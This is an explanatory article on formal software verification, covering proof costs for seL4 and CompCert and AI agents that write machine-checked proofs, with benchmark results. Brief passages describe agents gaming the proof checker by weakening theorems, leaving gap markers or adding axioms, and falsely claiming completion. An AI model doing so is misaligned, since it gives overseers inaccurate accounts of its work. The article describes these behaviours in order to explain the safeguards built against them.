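# Automating Formal Verification of Software with AI Agents, and What Would Make Verified Systems Routine

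## What is formal verification, and why has so little software been verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification for every input the specification covers. The specification states precisely what the program must do or must never do. A proof about real software runs to thousands of lines, more than anyone can reliably check by eye, so a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects it. *Deductive Proof using Frama-C* (Blanchard, 2025) dates the first program proof to Alan Turing in 1949 and the first practical success to 1998, with the software for Paris Metro line 14.

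Very few programs have such a proof, because for decades specialists had to write each one by hand. Since 2025, language models working as agents have done a growing share of that writing. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it edits files, runs tools, reads the results and tries again. The agent harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and rules, and coordinates the agents when there are several. Providers count and bill the work in tokens, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a compiler researcher's account from April 2026, describes an agent that wrote 7,800 lines of a compiler proof in about four days, where a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months. A very small program shows most easily what those lines consist of and why they used to take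 months.

### One function and one claim

Teachers of the subject like to start with a function that returns the absolute value of an integer. In C it looks like this:

```
int abs(int x) {
    if (x >= 0) return x;
    return -x;
}
```

Suppose the specification for an absolute-value function is the single claim "the result is never negative". Whether this is true depends on what `int` means, though most programmers would accept it without checking. The claim holds for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit machine integer runs only from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. Negating the lowest number gives 2³¹, which does not fit. In Java the result wraps around, so the absolute value of −2³¹ is −2³¹ again, which OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* describes as "surprising, but true". The C standard leaves the outcome undefined, so a C compiler may do anything with it.

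A proof therefore needs a machine model as well as a program and a specification. The machine model is a mathematical description of the processor, operating system or programming language on which the program runs. Here it determines what `-x` does. Changing the machine model can change whether the program is proved correct. Frade, in *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C*, ran this function through Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, with a slightly fuller specification and without overflow checks. Frama-C proved all three goals in a few milliseconds and printed the warning "Missing RTE guards" (RTE is short for run-time errors). In that mode the tool assumes that nothing overflows. With the guards switched on the proof fails, and Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013), in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, asked their students to explain why.

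Testing would probably have missed it. A test runs the program on one input and looks at the answer. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs to this function and exactly one of them is bad. The chance that a million random tests include it is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02%. For an even chance one would need some three billion tests. That is a little unfair to testers, who know to try extreme values first, and to fuzzing, which means testing a program with very many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, since many fuzzing tools also favour odd values. With a single 32-bit argument one could even run every input there is. With two arguments there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and at a billion a second they would take nearly six centuries.

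Programmers do overlook this case. Error Prone, a bug-finding tool for Java, has a warning called *MathAbsoluteNegative* because people apply `Math.abs` to a random number or a fingerprint and expect a positive result. Very rarely, the result is negative. Java's own binary search had a similar bug, in which adding two array positions could overflow. Blanchard dates the first binary search algorithm to 1946 and the discovery that nearly all implementations had this bug to 2006.

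An attempt to prove the claim splits into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x < 0, the function returns the machine's negation of x, which equals the true −x as long as −x is at most 2³¹ − 1, meaning x is at least −2³¹ + 1. But the machine model guarantees only that x is at least −2³¹. The proof cannot be completed because the claim is false for the one remaining value, −2³¹, an input that the million tests would almost certainly have missed.

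The programmer then has to decide whether to change the specification or the code. Adding the precondition x > −2³¹ to the specification means that every caller has to show that it never passes −2³¹. As an example of changing the code, Java 15 added a second method, `absExact`, which throws an exception for that value.

Verification tools do this reasoning mechanically, in a notation from the late 1960s that bears the names of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. The triple {P} c {Q} means that if P holds before the code c runs, then Q holds when it finishes. Edsger Dijkstra later turned this into a calculation. WP(c, Q), the weakest precondition, is the least one must assume beforehand for Q to hold afterwards, and a tool computes it by working backwards through the code. For the absolute-value function and the claim "result ≥ 0" it comes to

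(x ≥ 0 → x ≥ 0) ∧ (x < 0 → neg(x) ≥ 0),

where neg is negation in the machine model. To prove {P} c {Q} it is then enough to prove that P implies WP(c, Q). A statement of this kind, which someone or something must prove before the whole program counts as verified, is a proof obligation. Here the left half is trivial and the right half is the one that fails. Even a modest program produces obligations by the hundred, most of them dull. (One trap in the notation: a loop that runs for ever satisfies every Q, since it never reaches the point at which Q would have to hold. Tools therefore prove termination separately, by finding a quantity that falls with each pass and cannot fall for ever.)

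Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, so no machine can generate the obligations for every program and always prove or refute them. Blanchard presents the existing methods as different responses to this limit. Testing does not cover every input. Abstract interpretation approximates all the values a variable might take, so it is inexact and raises false alarms. Deductive proof, the subject here, is exact and covers every input, but it is not fully automatic, and somebody has to supply the ideas the machine cannot find.

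### Proof assistants and SMT-based tools

How the user supplies those ideas depends on the tool. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user states a theorem and then enters elementary steps that break it into smaller goals until none are left. Long proofs use lemmas, which are helper statements with their own proofs that later steps can cite. Rocq builds a complete proof object from the user's steps, and a small proof checker then checks that object from scratch, as Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. This checker is called the kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Because it checks every step, it rejects a wrong one no matter who or what wrote it.

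A checked proof means what it seems to mean only if everything it relies on but does not prove is right. Verification engineers call this the trusted base, and it includes the specification, the machine model, the checker and the hardware.

Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, Verus does a similar job for Rust, and F\* is a functional language that also lets users write proofs step by step. All three instead hand most of their proof obligations to an SMT solver, usually Z3. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides many logical formulas, especially formulas about arithmetic, arrays and equality. People write and annotate the code, and the solver proves the steps between annotations. Dafny's getting-started guide also uses the absolute-value function. Dafny proves 0 ≤ y there with no proof text because its `int` is the unbounded integer of mathematics.

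Annotations become harder to write when a program contains loops. A post on the Dafny blog gives a short example. A method computes the whole-number square root of N by starting r at 0 and adding 1 for as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Its specification is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². Dafny rejects the method even though the code and specification are both correct, because the solver cannot determine in advance how many times the loop will run. Adding one line that states the invariant r² ≤ N fixes this. An invariant is a condition that stays true at every step of a loop or of a running system. This one holds at the start because 0 ≤ N. Each pass preserves it because the loop raises r only after checking that (r + 1)² ≤ N. When the loop stops, that check has failed, so N < (r + 1)², which together with the invariant gives the whole specification. Z3 confirms each of these facts without help, but a human had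 to think of the invariant.

Annotations also keep the work modular. When Dafny checks code that calls `Abs(3)`, it uses the contract of `Abs` and ignores the body, so a change to the body requires re-verifying `Abs` but not the code that calls it. If the only postcondition is 0 ≤ y, however, an assertion that the result is 3 fails, because a method that always returns 0 would also satisfy the contract.

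A proof assistant leaves most of the labour to the user but keeps the trusted base small. An SMT-based tool saves a great deal of labour, but it relies on the solver being correct, which adds a large and intricate program to the trusted base. Its failures are also harder to diagnose. A failed proof in Dafny can mean that the code is wrong, that the specification is wrong or that the solver needs another hint, and according to Dafny's guide, telling these apart can be difficult. A proof assistant at least shows the unfinished goal. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) charts the range of methods, from automatic analysers that cover very large programs but establish only basic safety to proof assistants, which can establish full correctness of much smaller programs. Two projects from the 2000s took proof assistants much further than most people had thought practical, and both recorded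 the effort involved.

### What two large proofs cost by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the smallest workable core of an operating system, which runs with full control of the hardware and keeps everything else apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof, in Isabelle, had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of C and, by the reckoning of Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, half a working day for each line of C.

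The raw ratio needs two corrections, one that lowers it and one that raises it. The 200,000 lines include general libraries and machine-generated proofs; the two main stages of the proof account for 165,000. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified, because the proof left out the code that starts the machine. A fair summary is between 20 and 27 lines of proof per line of C.

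The team described the kernel at three levels and proved that each level faithfully implements the one above. The top level is an abstract specification, which defines what each operation does. Its scheduler, for instance, may pick any thread that is ready to run. The middle level is an executable specification, which the team translated automatically from a prototype written in Haskell. Its scheduler searches a set of priority queues. The bottom level is the C code. To connect two levels, the team defined a relation between their states and proved that whenever the lower level takes a step, the upper level has a matching step after which the relation still holds. Together, the two proofs show that the C code behaves only in ways the abstract specification allows.

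| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype of the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| C implementation | about 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and automation | about 9 person-years |
| Proof that the executable specification implements the abstract one | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code implements the executable specification | just under 3 person-years |

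Verifying the C code took surprisingly little of this effort. The upper half of the proof, which concerns the design, took eight person-years, nearly three times as long as the lower half. Klein and colleagues attribute 80% of those eight person-years to invariants, which are facts that stay true while the kernel runs. Establishing the more than 150 invariants therefore took over six person-years, more than half of all the work specific to seL4.

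Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every function in the kernel must preserve them. For example, seL4 keeps its queues as doubly linked lists, and one invariant requires every back link to point to the right neighbour. The proof must show that the functions that edit the lists preserve this invariant, and also that no other function breaks it by accidentally overwriting a pointer. Deleting objects was even harder to verify. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it makes one quick comparison of pointers to check whether anything still depends on that block. Proving that this check is enough required a chain of invariants about every reference in the system.

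Every operation must preserve every invariant, so the work of verification grows roughly with the number of operations multiplied by the number of invariants. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that effort rises with the square of the size of the specification. Splitting a system into independent modules slows this growth, but a good microkernel can't be split much because its few functions all depend on one another.

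Besides verifying the kernel, the proof exposed 144 defects in its C code. Student projects and a port to another processor had already found 16 others before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misread specifications and changes made in one part of the code but not another, and many would have let someone crash the kernel or break its security.

CompCert, a C compiler built by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, took less work. Its theorem is that if the source program cannot go wrong, the machine code behaves exactly as the source does, though the compiler may also refuse to produce any code. Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years of work. The compiler makes up 14% of those lines, definitions of the languages involved 10%, and the correctness proof 76%, or about five lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio is lower partly because Leroy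 wrote the compiler in Rocq's own functional language, so he could reason about it directly, without first building a model of C's memory and pointers to describe his own program.

Another part of the labour in verifying CompCert was finding the right statement to prove. One of its stages assigns a program's unlimited supply of temporary variables to the processor's few registers. Proving the stage correct requires a relation between the state of the program before and after the stage. The relation that works requires a temporary to hold the same value as its register only if the program may still read that temporary. Requiring them to match at all times would be too strong, because it would stop two temporaries from using one register at different times, and sharing registers is the purpose of the stage. Once Leroy had the right condition, the rest of the proof was, in his words, "routine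 case inspection". A proof of this sort consists of a few ideas and many routine cases, and in 2009 a specialist had to supply both.

He also avoided some of the proof work by checking solutions, which is often much easier than proving that the method for finding them never fails. The algorithm that picks the registers uses a heuristic that is awkward to prove correct, so CompCert leaves it unproved. A small verified program checks each answer instead, and compilation stops if the answer is wrong.

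Published figures for CompCert vary because the compiler kept growing. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, while the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives around 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. The early figures are fairly close to those for seL4, with about 14,000 lines of Rocq per person-year on CompCert and 10,000 lines of Isabelle on seL4, research and tool-building included. Lines in different languages are a crude measure, but two teams with different tools and very different programs wrote formal text at similar rates, which suggests that the size of the proof determined the effort.

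Verification takes further work after the first proof is finished. When the program or its specification changes, the existing proof may have to be changed so that it holds again, which is called proof repair. Small optimisations of seL4 needed little repair. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. But adding a new kind of single-use access right, which changed under 5% of the code, broke properties that other proofs relied on, and the repair took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that by then there were more than a million lines of proof, covering further processors and security properties. Even so, the verification applies only to seL4 running on a single processor core.

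### Who could afford it

Klein and colleagues estimated that building and verifying a second, similar kernel with the existing tools would take about eight person-years. A standard estimate for writing seL4 conventionally, with no assurance, was four person-years. Doubling the cost of development is too expensive for most software, but it was good value where customers or regulators already demanded rigorous security evaluation. By the industry's rule of thumb, certification at one of the upper levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for such evaluation, cost about $10,000 a line, or $87 million for a program the size of seL4, and it did not prove that the code was correct.

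This largely explains which programs got verified. Kernels and compilers are small compared with the software that relies on them, and one proof benefits everyone who uses them. Heiser says the effort behind seL4 makes sense only for something so widely reusable. Cryptographic code is also compact, and its specification already exists as mathematics; Firefox uses routines from HACL\*, a verified library. In avionics, a fault can kill, and reviewers expect expensive evidence anyway. Leroy chose CompCert's first processor because it was popular in aircraft. Some teams in that industry turned off all compiler optimisations and read the resulting machine code by hand. Blanchard lists proofs about parts of the Airbus A380's flight control software from 2005, and slides at the Collège de France (2021) describe Airbus moving Frama-C's proof tool from its research department to operational teams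 from 2017 on.

These remained exceptions, even in their own industries. Kleppmann notes that most engineers who build medical devices and aircraft do not use formal methods, and makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4. In *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016) lists verified kernels, compilers, file systems and distributed systems, but admits that the field was "still far from mainstream" and that each project took several person-years or even person-decades.

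Larger programs were out of reach. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* extrapolates from seL4 on the assumption that effort grows with the square of code size. At eight person-years for 10,000 lines, that rule gives 128 million person-years for the 40 million lines of Linux. This estimate is too crude to take literally, because it stretches a single data point by a factor of four thousand and makes no allowance for modules. But it would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for anyone to have considered the project with human labour.

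For nearly everything else, verification was not worth the cost. Kleppmann observes that bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of a bug, while the developer would have to pay for the proof. He expects AI to change these economics.

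## How does an AI agent produce a machine-checked proof?

An agent arrives at a proof by trial and error, often with dozens of attempts for a single lemma. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the program, its specification and the definitions around them, and searches the project and its libraries for lemmas that might be useful.
2. It states the theorem in the language of the proof assistant, unless a tool such as Frama-C has already generated the statement from annotated code.
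3. It sketches a proof and marks the gaps. In Lean the marker is the word `sorry`, which the proof assistant lets pass for the time being with a warning.
4. It runs the proof assistant on the file.
5. It reads the error, together with the goal still open at that point and the facts available for proving it.
6. It repairs the proof by citing another lemma, splitting the cases differently or starting again on a new plan. If a gap is too big to fill at once, the agent splits off a lemma, which gets its own statement, sketch and proof.
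7. It returns to step 4 until no error and no gap remains.

Sketching first saves work, because the agent finds out whether the outline holds together before it has proved any of the parts.

A gap may also stay open because the statement is false, as the claim about absolute values was. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), a project that formalises logic in Lean, the proving agent reports one of three outcomes for each theorem: proved, partly proved or false. The project doesn't measure quality by the number of gaps, because an agent could then close them simply by making the theorems easier. A faithful statement counts as progress even if its proof has a gap, but a statement with the wrong meaning must be removed even if it has been proved.

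### Why invented steps do no harm

Language models cite lemmas that do not exist and draw conclusions that do not follow. Kleppmann still considers writing proof scripts one of the best uses for them, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. An invented lemma fails because there is no proof of it for the kernel to check, and a step that does not follow fails however plausible it looks.

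The rejected steps still use time and tokens. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an agent called AutoRocq. One obligation in its tests, taken from a C program, was essentially to prove that if i is a whole number from −9 to 10 and i² is at least 100, then i = 10. AutoRocq's proof splits the possibilities into 10, −10 and the numbers from −9 to 9. The range rules out −10, and the numbers from −9 to 9 have squares of at most 81. The agent tried 59 steps, of which Rocq rejected 48, and finished in 157 seconds. A verification expert with a year's practical experience of Rocq spent 20 minutes on the same obligation.

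The kernel checks the steps of a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. An agent can get a project through the checker by weakening the theorem, leaving a gap marker in place or adding an axiom, which is a statement the proof assistant accepts without proof. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the agent's claim that it has finished, and accepts a proof only if the whole project passes Rocq, the theorem matches a copy saved beforehand, and a search finds no gap markers or new axioms.

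### An example: reversing a list

Some failures call for a different theorem, and no amount of retrying will get round them. A standard classroom exercise shows one. Here are two ways to reverse a list, written in Lean:

```
def rev : List α → List α
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

def revAcc : List α → List α → List α
  | [],      acc => acc
  | x :: xs, acc => revAcc xs (x :: acc)
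```

The notation `x :: xs` stands for a list with first element x and remainder xs, and `++` joins two lists. The ordinary function, `rev`, reverses the remainder and puts x at the end. It is easy to understand but slow, because each join copies everything reversed so far. Reversing 1,000 elements this way takes 499,500 copies. `revAcc` needs only about 1,000 steps because it moves the elements one by one onto the front of a second list, the accumulator. For [1, 2, 3], the accumulator starts empty and becomes [1], then [2, 1], then [3, 2, 1].

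A programmer would run `revAcc` and treat `rev` as its specification. The agent must prove that the two agree when the accumulator starts empty. It sketches a proof by induction, which means proving the claim for the empty list and then proving it for `x :: xs` on the assumption that it holds for `xs`:

```
theorem revAcc_nil (l : List α) : revAcc l [] = rev l := by
  induction l with
  | nil => rfl
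  | cons x xs ih => sorry
```

The empty case holds by definition, which is what `rfl` means. In the other case the agent replaces the gap with a step that unfolds the two definitions, and Lean displays what is left:

```
ih : revAcc xs [] = rev xs
⊢ revAcc xs [x] = rev xs ++ [x]
```

The line marked `ih` is the induction hypothesis, which the proof may assume, and the line after `⊢` is the goal. The natural next step is to rewrite the goal with the hypothesis, but Lean rejects this because the hypothesis is about `revAcc xs []` and the goal contains `revAcc xs [x]`. The element `x` has already moved into the accumulator, and the hypothesis covers only an empty one. A second induction, on `xs`, leads to the same problem with two elements in the accumulator.

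The failed goal does contain a hint. It equates `revAcc xs [x]` with `rev xs ++ [x]`, and nothing about that pattern seems to depend on the accumulator being `[x]`. So the agent states a new lemma for any accumulator at all:

```
theorem revAcc_eq (l acc : List α) :
    revAcc l acc = rev l ++ acc := by
  induction l generalizing acc with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [revAcc, rev, ih]
```

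The words `generalizing acc` make the hypothesis available for every accumulator. The goal is now `revAcc xs (x :: acc) = (rev xs ++ [x]) ++ acc`. Applying the hypothesis to the accumulator `x :: acc` turns the left side into `rev xs ++ (x :: acc)`, which is the same list as the right side, and Lean's simplifier `simp` confirms it. The original theorem follows in one line, since joining an empty list to the end changes nothing:

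```
theorem revAcc_nil (l : List α) : revAcc l [] = rev l := by
  simp [revAcc_eq]
```

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction because it also gives the proof a stronger hypothesis to work from. Zhou and colleagues designed their agent to show the model several failures at once, partly because similar goals in different branches can be a sign that the proof needs a different case split or a stronger induction hypothesis.

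### From single steps to coding agents

Around 2020, systems such as Proverbot9001 and Tactician learned from existing proofs to predict the next step, and a search procedure used these predictions to try to build a complete proof. CoqGym, a widely used training set, contained 71,000 human-written proofs. But a step that Rocq accepts may not bring the proof closer to completion, and bad choices accumulate over a long proof. Zhou and colleagues cite a step-by-step prover for seL4 that succeeded on 77% of theorems overall but on only about 20% of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

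Large language models could write a whole proof at once, but their drafts often had a sensible plan with wrong details, such as references to nonexistent lemmas. PALM (2024) used fixed rules to repair the details and passed the rest to CoqHammer, a conventional automatic prover, but fixed rules could not replace a bad plan. Other systems made the plan explicit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces this approach from Draft-Sketch-Prove, which used an informal proof as the outline of the formal one, to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert, which broke a theorem into subgoals and then divided those further. COPRA ran a general-purpose model in a loop that could backtrack.

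Coding agents made much of this special machinery optional. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes its method as "deliberately coarse". The method gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, and lets the agent choose how to write the proof.

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published in September 2025 by the formal methods company Galois, is a good record of what such an agent could do at the time. The author had got little help from models trained to prove single theorems, because most of the work was choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up large theorems and finding out why something had failed. Claude Code could attempt all of these tasks. Under the author's direction, it formalised about half of a 2009 paper on concurrent programs in 2,535 lines of Lean.

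Occasionally the agent finished a large task on the first attempt, but it usually needed a few rounds of correction. Fairly often it got stuck and kept trying variations of one idea, especially after a change to a central definition. The failures that took the most time to fix were rare. In these, the agent misunderstood a concept without causing an error, recorded the mistake in its comments, and built on those comments in later rounds. Finding and removing such mistakes took so long that the author thought the project had probably been slower than doing it by hand.

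A year later, agents needed much less of this supervision. In August 2026 Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic describes the work as largely autonomous. By Anthropic's count, the proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, several thousand times as much as the Galois experiment produced. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a student who had taken one class in proof assistants describes formalising a research paper with Claude Opus 4.7. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that they had to design special workflows for their agents in February and March 2026, but considered these largely unnecessary by November.

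Those examples all come from mathematics or theory. The nearest software equivalent is *CompCert4Lean* (2026), in which parallel coding agents moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, using the original proofs as a guide. *CompCert4Lean* still warns of the kind of mistake that took up so much of the Galois author's time, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

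### Looking up lemmas and inventing them

Several groups have built agents specifically for proofs about programs and measured how much each component contributes by switching off one at a time.

AutoRocq can query Rocq in the middle of a proof to find the lemma it needs in a large library. Earlier systems chose a list of lemmas for the model in advance, and the list was often far too long or missing the one that mattered. AutoRocq found one of the facts it needed for the i² problem by searching for every lemma of the form |a| ≤ b. If a step fails three times, the agent makes a query before trying again. It also receives the proof as a tree of open and closed goals and keeps a record of steps that have worked before.

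Tu and colleagues tested AutoRocq on 641 proof obligations from 131 C programs, averaging 43 lines each, in SV-COMP, a collection used in software-verification competitions. Using GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved 198 obligations, or 31%, while Copra, the best of the earlier systems, proved 179. AutoRocq's lead came entirely from obligations about arithmetic overflow, of which it proved 92 and Copra 67. Copra was slightly ahead on loop invariants and functional correctness. On a sample of 70 obligations, removing the queries lowered AutoRocq's success rate from 44% to 30%, and removing any one of the other components lowered it by three to six points. Making a query after every error also reduced performance, apparently because it gave the model irrelevant lemmas.

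AutoRocq had more trouble with larger code. It proved 12 of 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions, such as those that copy strings and move blocks of memory, and 18 when it could also call CoqHammer. Its SV-COMP score probably understates its ability a little, because some of the obligations may be false. A language model guessed the loop invariants in those programs, and the team tested the guesses but did not prove them.

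Sometimes no library contains the lemma an agent needs. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes LemmaNet, an extension of AutoRocq that can invent lemmas. The paper's main example is `hex2bin`, a Linux function that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they stand for. One of its loop invariants is that the reading position never falls before the start of the input. A person sees at once that this is true, because the position only moves forward, two characters at a time. But Frama-C turns the invariant into a page of formulas about memory regions, offsets and integer ranges, and AutoRocq could not prove it in that form.

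LemmaNet first reads the source code and writes its own short version of the obligation, in terms of the program. The model may have misread the code, so the agent uses this version only as a guide to proving the real obligation. It compares the short version with Frama-C's and looks for lemmas that connect the two. For `hex2bin`, it found two lemmas. The first is that if address p is at or before address q in the same block of memory, p is also at or before q plus any non-negative offset. The second is that any two addresses Frama-C can put in order must lie in the same block. With these lemmas, proving Frama-C's obligation takes only a few more steps. During the proof, the agent can also adapt a lemma that does not quite fit or propose a new one. Rocq checks every lemma that the final proof uses.

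Zhao and colleagues reran the older agents with the same newer model, GPT-5.2, so comparing the two studies separates the effect of the model from that of the agents' design. They also added 300 harder obligations from larger C projects, including parts of Linux and a parser for security certificates.

| Agent | Model | SV-COMP obligations proved (of 641) | Harder obligations proved (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
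| Copra | GPT-4.1 | 179 | not tested |
| AutoRocq | GPT-4.1 | 198 | not tested |
| Copra | GPT-5.2 | 209 | 31 |
| AutoRocq | GPT-5.2 | 247 | 40 |
| LemmaNet | GPT-5.2 | 298 | 66 |

On the SV-COMP programs, AutoRocq completed 49 more proofs with the newer model, and inventing lemmas added another 51. Preparing lemmas before the proof helped only when LemmaNet read the program's source code. With those lemmas, it proved 364 obligations across both sets. It proved 328 when it invented lemmas only during the proof, and 301 when it also prepared some beforehand from Frama-C's formulas alone.

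LemmaNet cost an average of about $0.48 per obligation on SV-COMP, with $0.12 for preparing the lemmas and $0.36 for the proof attempts. On the harder set it cost about $1.20, with $0.17 for the lemmas and $1.03 for the attempts. If these averages include failed attempts, each of the 66 hard obligations that LemmaNet proved cost about $5.50.

The additional lemmas sometimes hindered proofs. LemmaNet failed on 25 obligations that AutoRocq had proved. In 12, the new definitions clashed with existing ones; in 7, the agent spent too many steps perfecting a lemma when a suitable one already existed; and in 6, the extra material led it to a worse plan. LemmaNet's lemmas also tend to be simple facts about memory, number types and arithmetic, so they help little when a proof needs a deep idea. More than three quarters of the harder obligations remained unproved.

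### Editing a tree instead of a file

Most agents write proofs as text, and *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of their cost to working this way. An error message gives a line number, so the agent must open the file there, read the surrounding code and often make another request to see the open goal. Each edit moves the lines below it, so the agent has to find its place again. Every request also sends the whole conversation back to the model, so even a short look at the file is expensive.

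The agent AoA edits the proof as a tree. Each node holds a proof step and the goals that the step produced. A node's label gives its position, so 2.1.4 is the fourth step for the first goal of step 2. Suppose the agent has to prove that inserting x into a search tree t adds x to the stored elements and changes nothing else. It fills node 1 with "induction on t". The reply shows goal 1.1, for an empty tree, and goal 1.2, for a tree with two branches, along with what the proof may assume in each, so the agent doesn't have to request this information separately.

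Each step is a command in Minilang, a simplified proof language for Isabelle. The commands match the moves people make in written proofs, such as splitting into cases or stating an intermediate fact, and automatic provers fill in the small logical steps. For the empty tree, the agent just enters "Obvious". The agent supplies each step as structured data, so the model does not need to have learned Minilang's syntax. Claude Opus 4.5 was released before the main collection of Minilang proofs became public, yet it solved 72 of 73 competition problems this way.

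Xu and colleagues compared AoA with Amazon's Isabelle Agent, which edits text, on 50 obligations from small but intricate verified programs. Both agents used GPT-5.5. AoA proved 46 obligations and Amazon's agent proved 19. On the obligations that both proved, Amazon's agent used 2.9 times as many tokens and made 3.9 times as many tool calls. Source text and open goals made up 63% of the input to Amazon's agent and 34% of the input to AoA. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of the tree from the benefit of Minilang, because Xu and colleagues saw no fair way to test either without the other. It also includes only one other agent, and the sample is small because running Amazon's agent on everything would have cost too much.

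When a step fails in AoA, the tree stops showing goals for later steps in the same block, so one error can hide the next. RAIN, the agent built by Zhou and colleagues, keeps proofs as text and addresses this problem by temporarily putting a gap marker over the failing branch. It then lets Rocq check the rest and returns up to three errors together, each with its open goal. Without these two kinds of feedback, the success rate per attempt fell only from 91% to 87%, but the full version cost about a quarter less because the agent needed fewer rounds.

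Specialized agent designs may matter less as models improve. With GPT-5.4, the general coding agent Codex succeeded slightly more often than RAIN on the same theorems, but cost 62 cents on average, compared with 52 for RAIN. In mathematics, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a basic agent that only alternates between writing and checking solved the same nine open Erdős problems as a more elaborate one, but cost more on the hardest. In both cases, the specialized design mainly saved money. However, AoA's 46 proofs against 19 suggest that on hard obligations about programs, a specialized design can still determine whether the agent finds a proof at all.

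## How well do agents perform on verification benchmarks?

AutoRocq and LemmaNet started from a finished program and specification, and only had to find the proof. Some benchmarks also require the agent to write the program, and a few supply little more than an English description. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had to write.

### What the agent receives and what it must return

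CLEVER requires the most. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 exercises from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The agent receives an English description and has four jobs:

1. It writes a formal specification in Lean.
2. It proves this equivalent to a reference specification, which a person wrote and which the agent does not see during the first step.
3. It writes the function.
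4. It proves that the function satisfies the reference.

An exercise counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs.

A carelessly written reference specification could reveal the program that the agent is supposed to write. For example, the obvious specification of the Fibonacci numbers states that f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(n + 2) = f(n) + f(n + 1). An agent can copy this into its code, which makes the proof trivial. Thakur and colleagues instead wrote references that Lean cannot run. Their Fibonacci reference gives logical rules for when v is the nth number, and the agent has to connect its code to those rules. Each reference took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review.

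*VERINA* (2025) also covers specifications, code and proofs, in 189 Lean tasks. The model fills in a template that may include the reference specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters point out in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that VERINA judges a generated specification mostly by testing it, because its automatic prover can rarely decide whether the specification is correct, while CLEVER requires a proof.

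The vericoding benchmark, released in September 2025, provides a formal specification for each problem and requires both the code and a proof that it meets the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) calls it the largest benchmark for verified code, with more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Lean was the hardest of the three languages at launch, with a pass rate of 27%.

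*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) moved benchmarking from single functions to whole repositories. It always supplies the specifications. In one mode the agent also receives the code and writes only the proofs, and in the other it writes both the code and the proofs.

| Benchmark | What the agent wrote | Result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 161 functions | specification, code, proofs | 1 solved (several models, 10 minutes each) | 59 solved (Claude Code with Opus 4.6, up to an hour per attempt) | Sosso and colleagues |
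| VERINA, 189 functions | code, proofs | 25% (nine models combined, five attempts each) | 96% (GPT-5.4 in an agent loop, 50 model calls) | Yao |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks, including VERINA | code, proofs | 22.5% (GPT-5, five or ten attempts) | 95% (GPT-5.4 in an agent loop, 50 model calls) | Yao |
| Vero, 43 repositories | code, proofs | not yet released | 27 completed (Codex with GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, 90 minutes) | Ye and colleagues |

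Newer models account for only part of the rise, because the 2026 agents also had more time and better tools. The CLEVER figure is low largely because the benchmark contains errors.

### Claude Code on CLEVER

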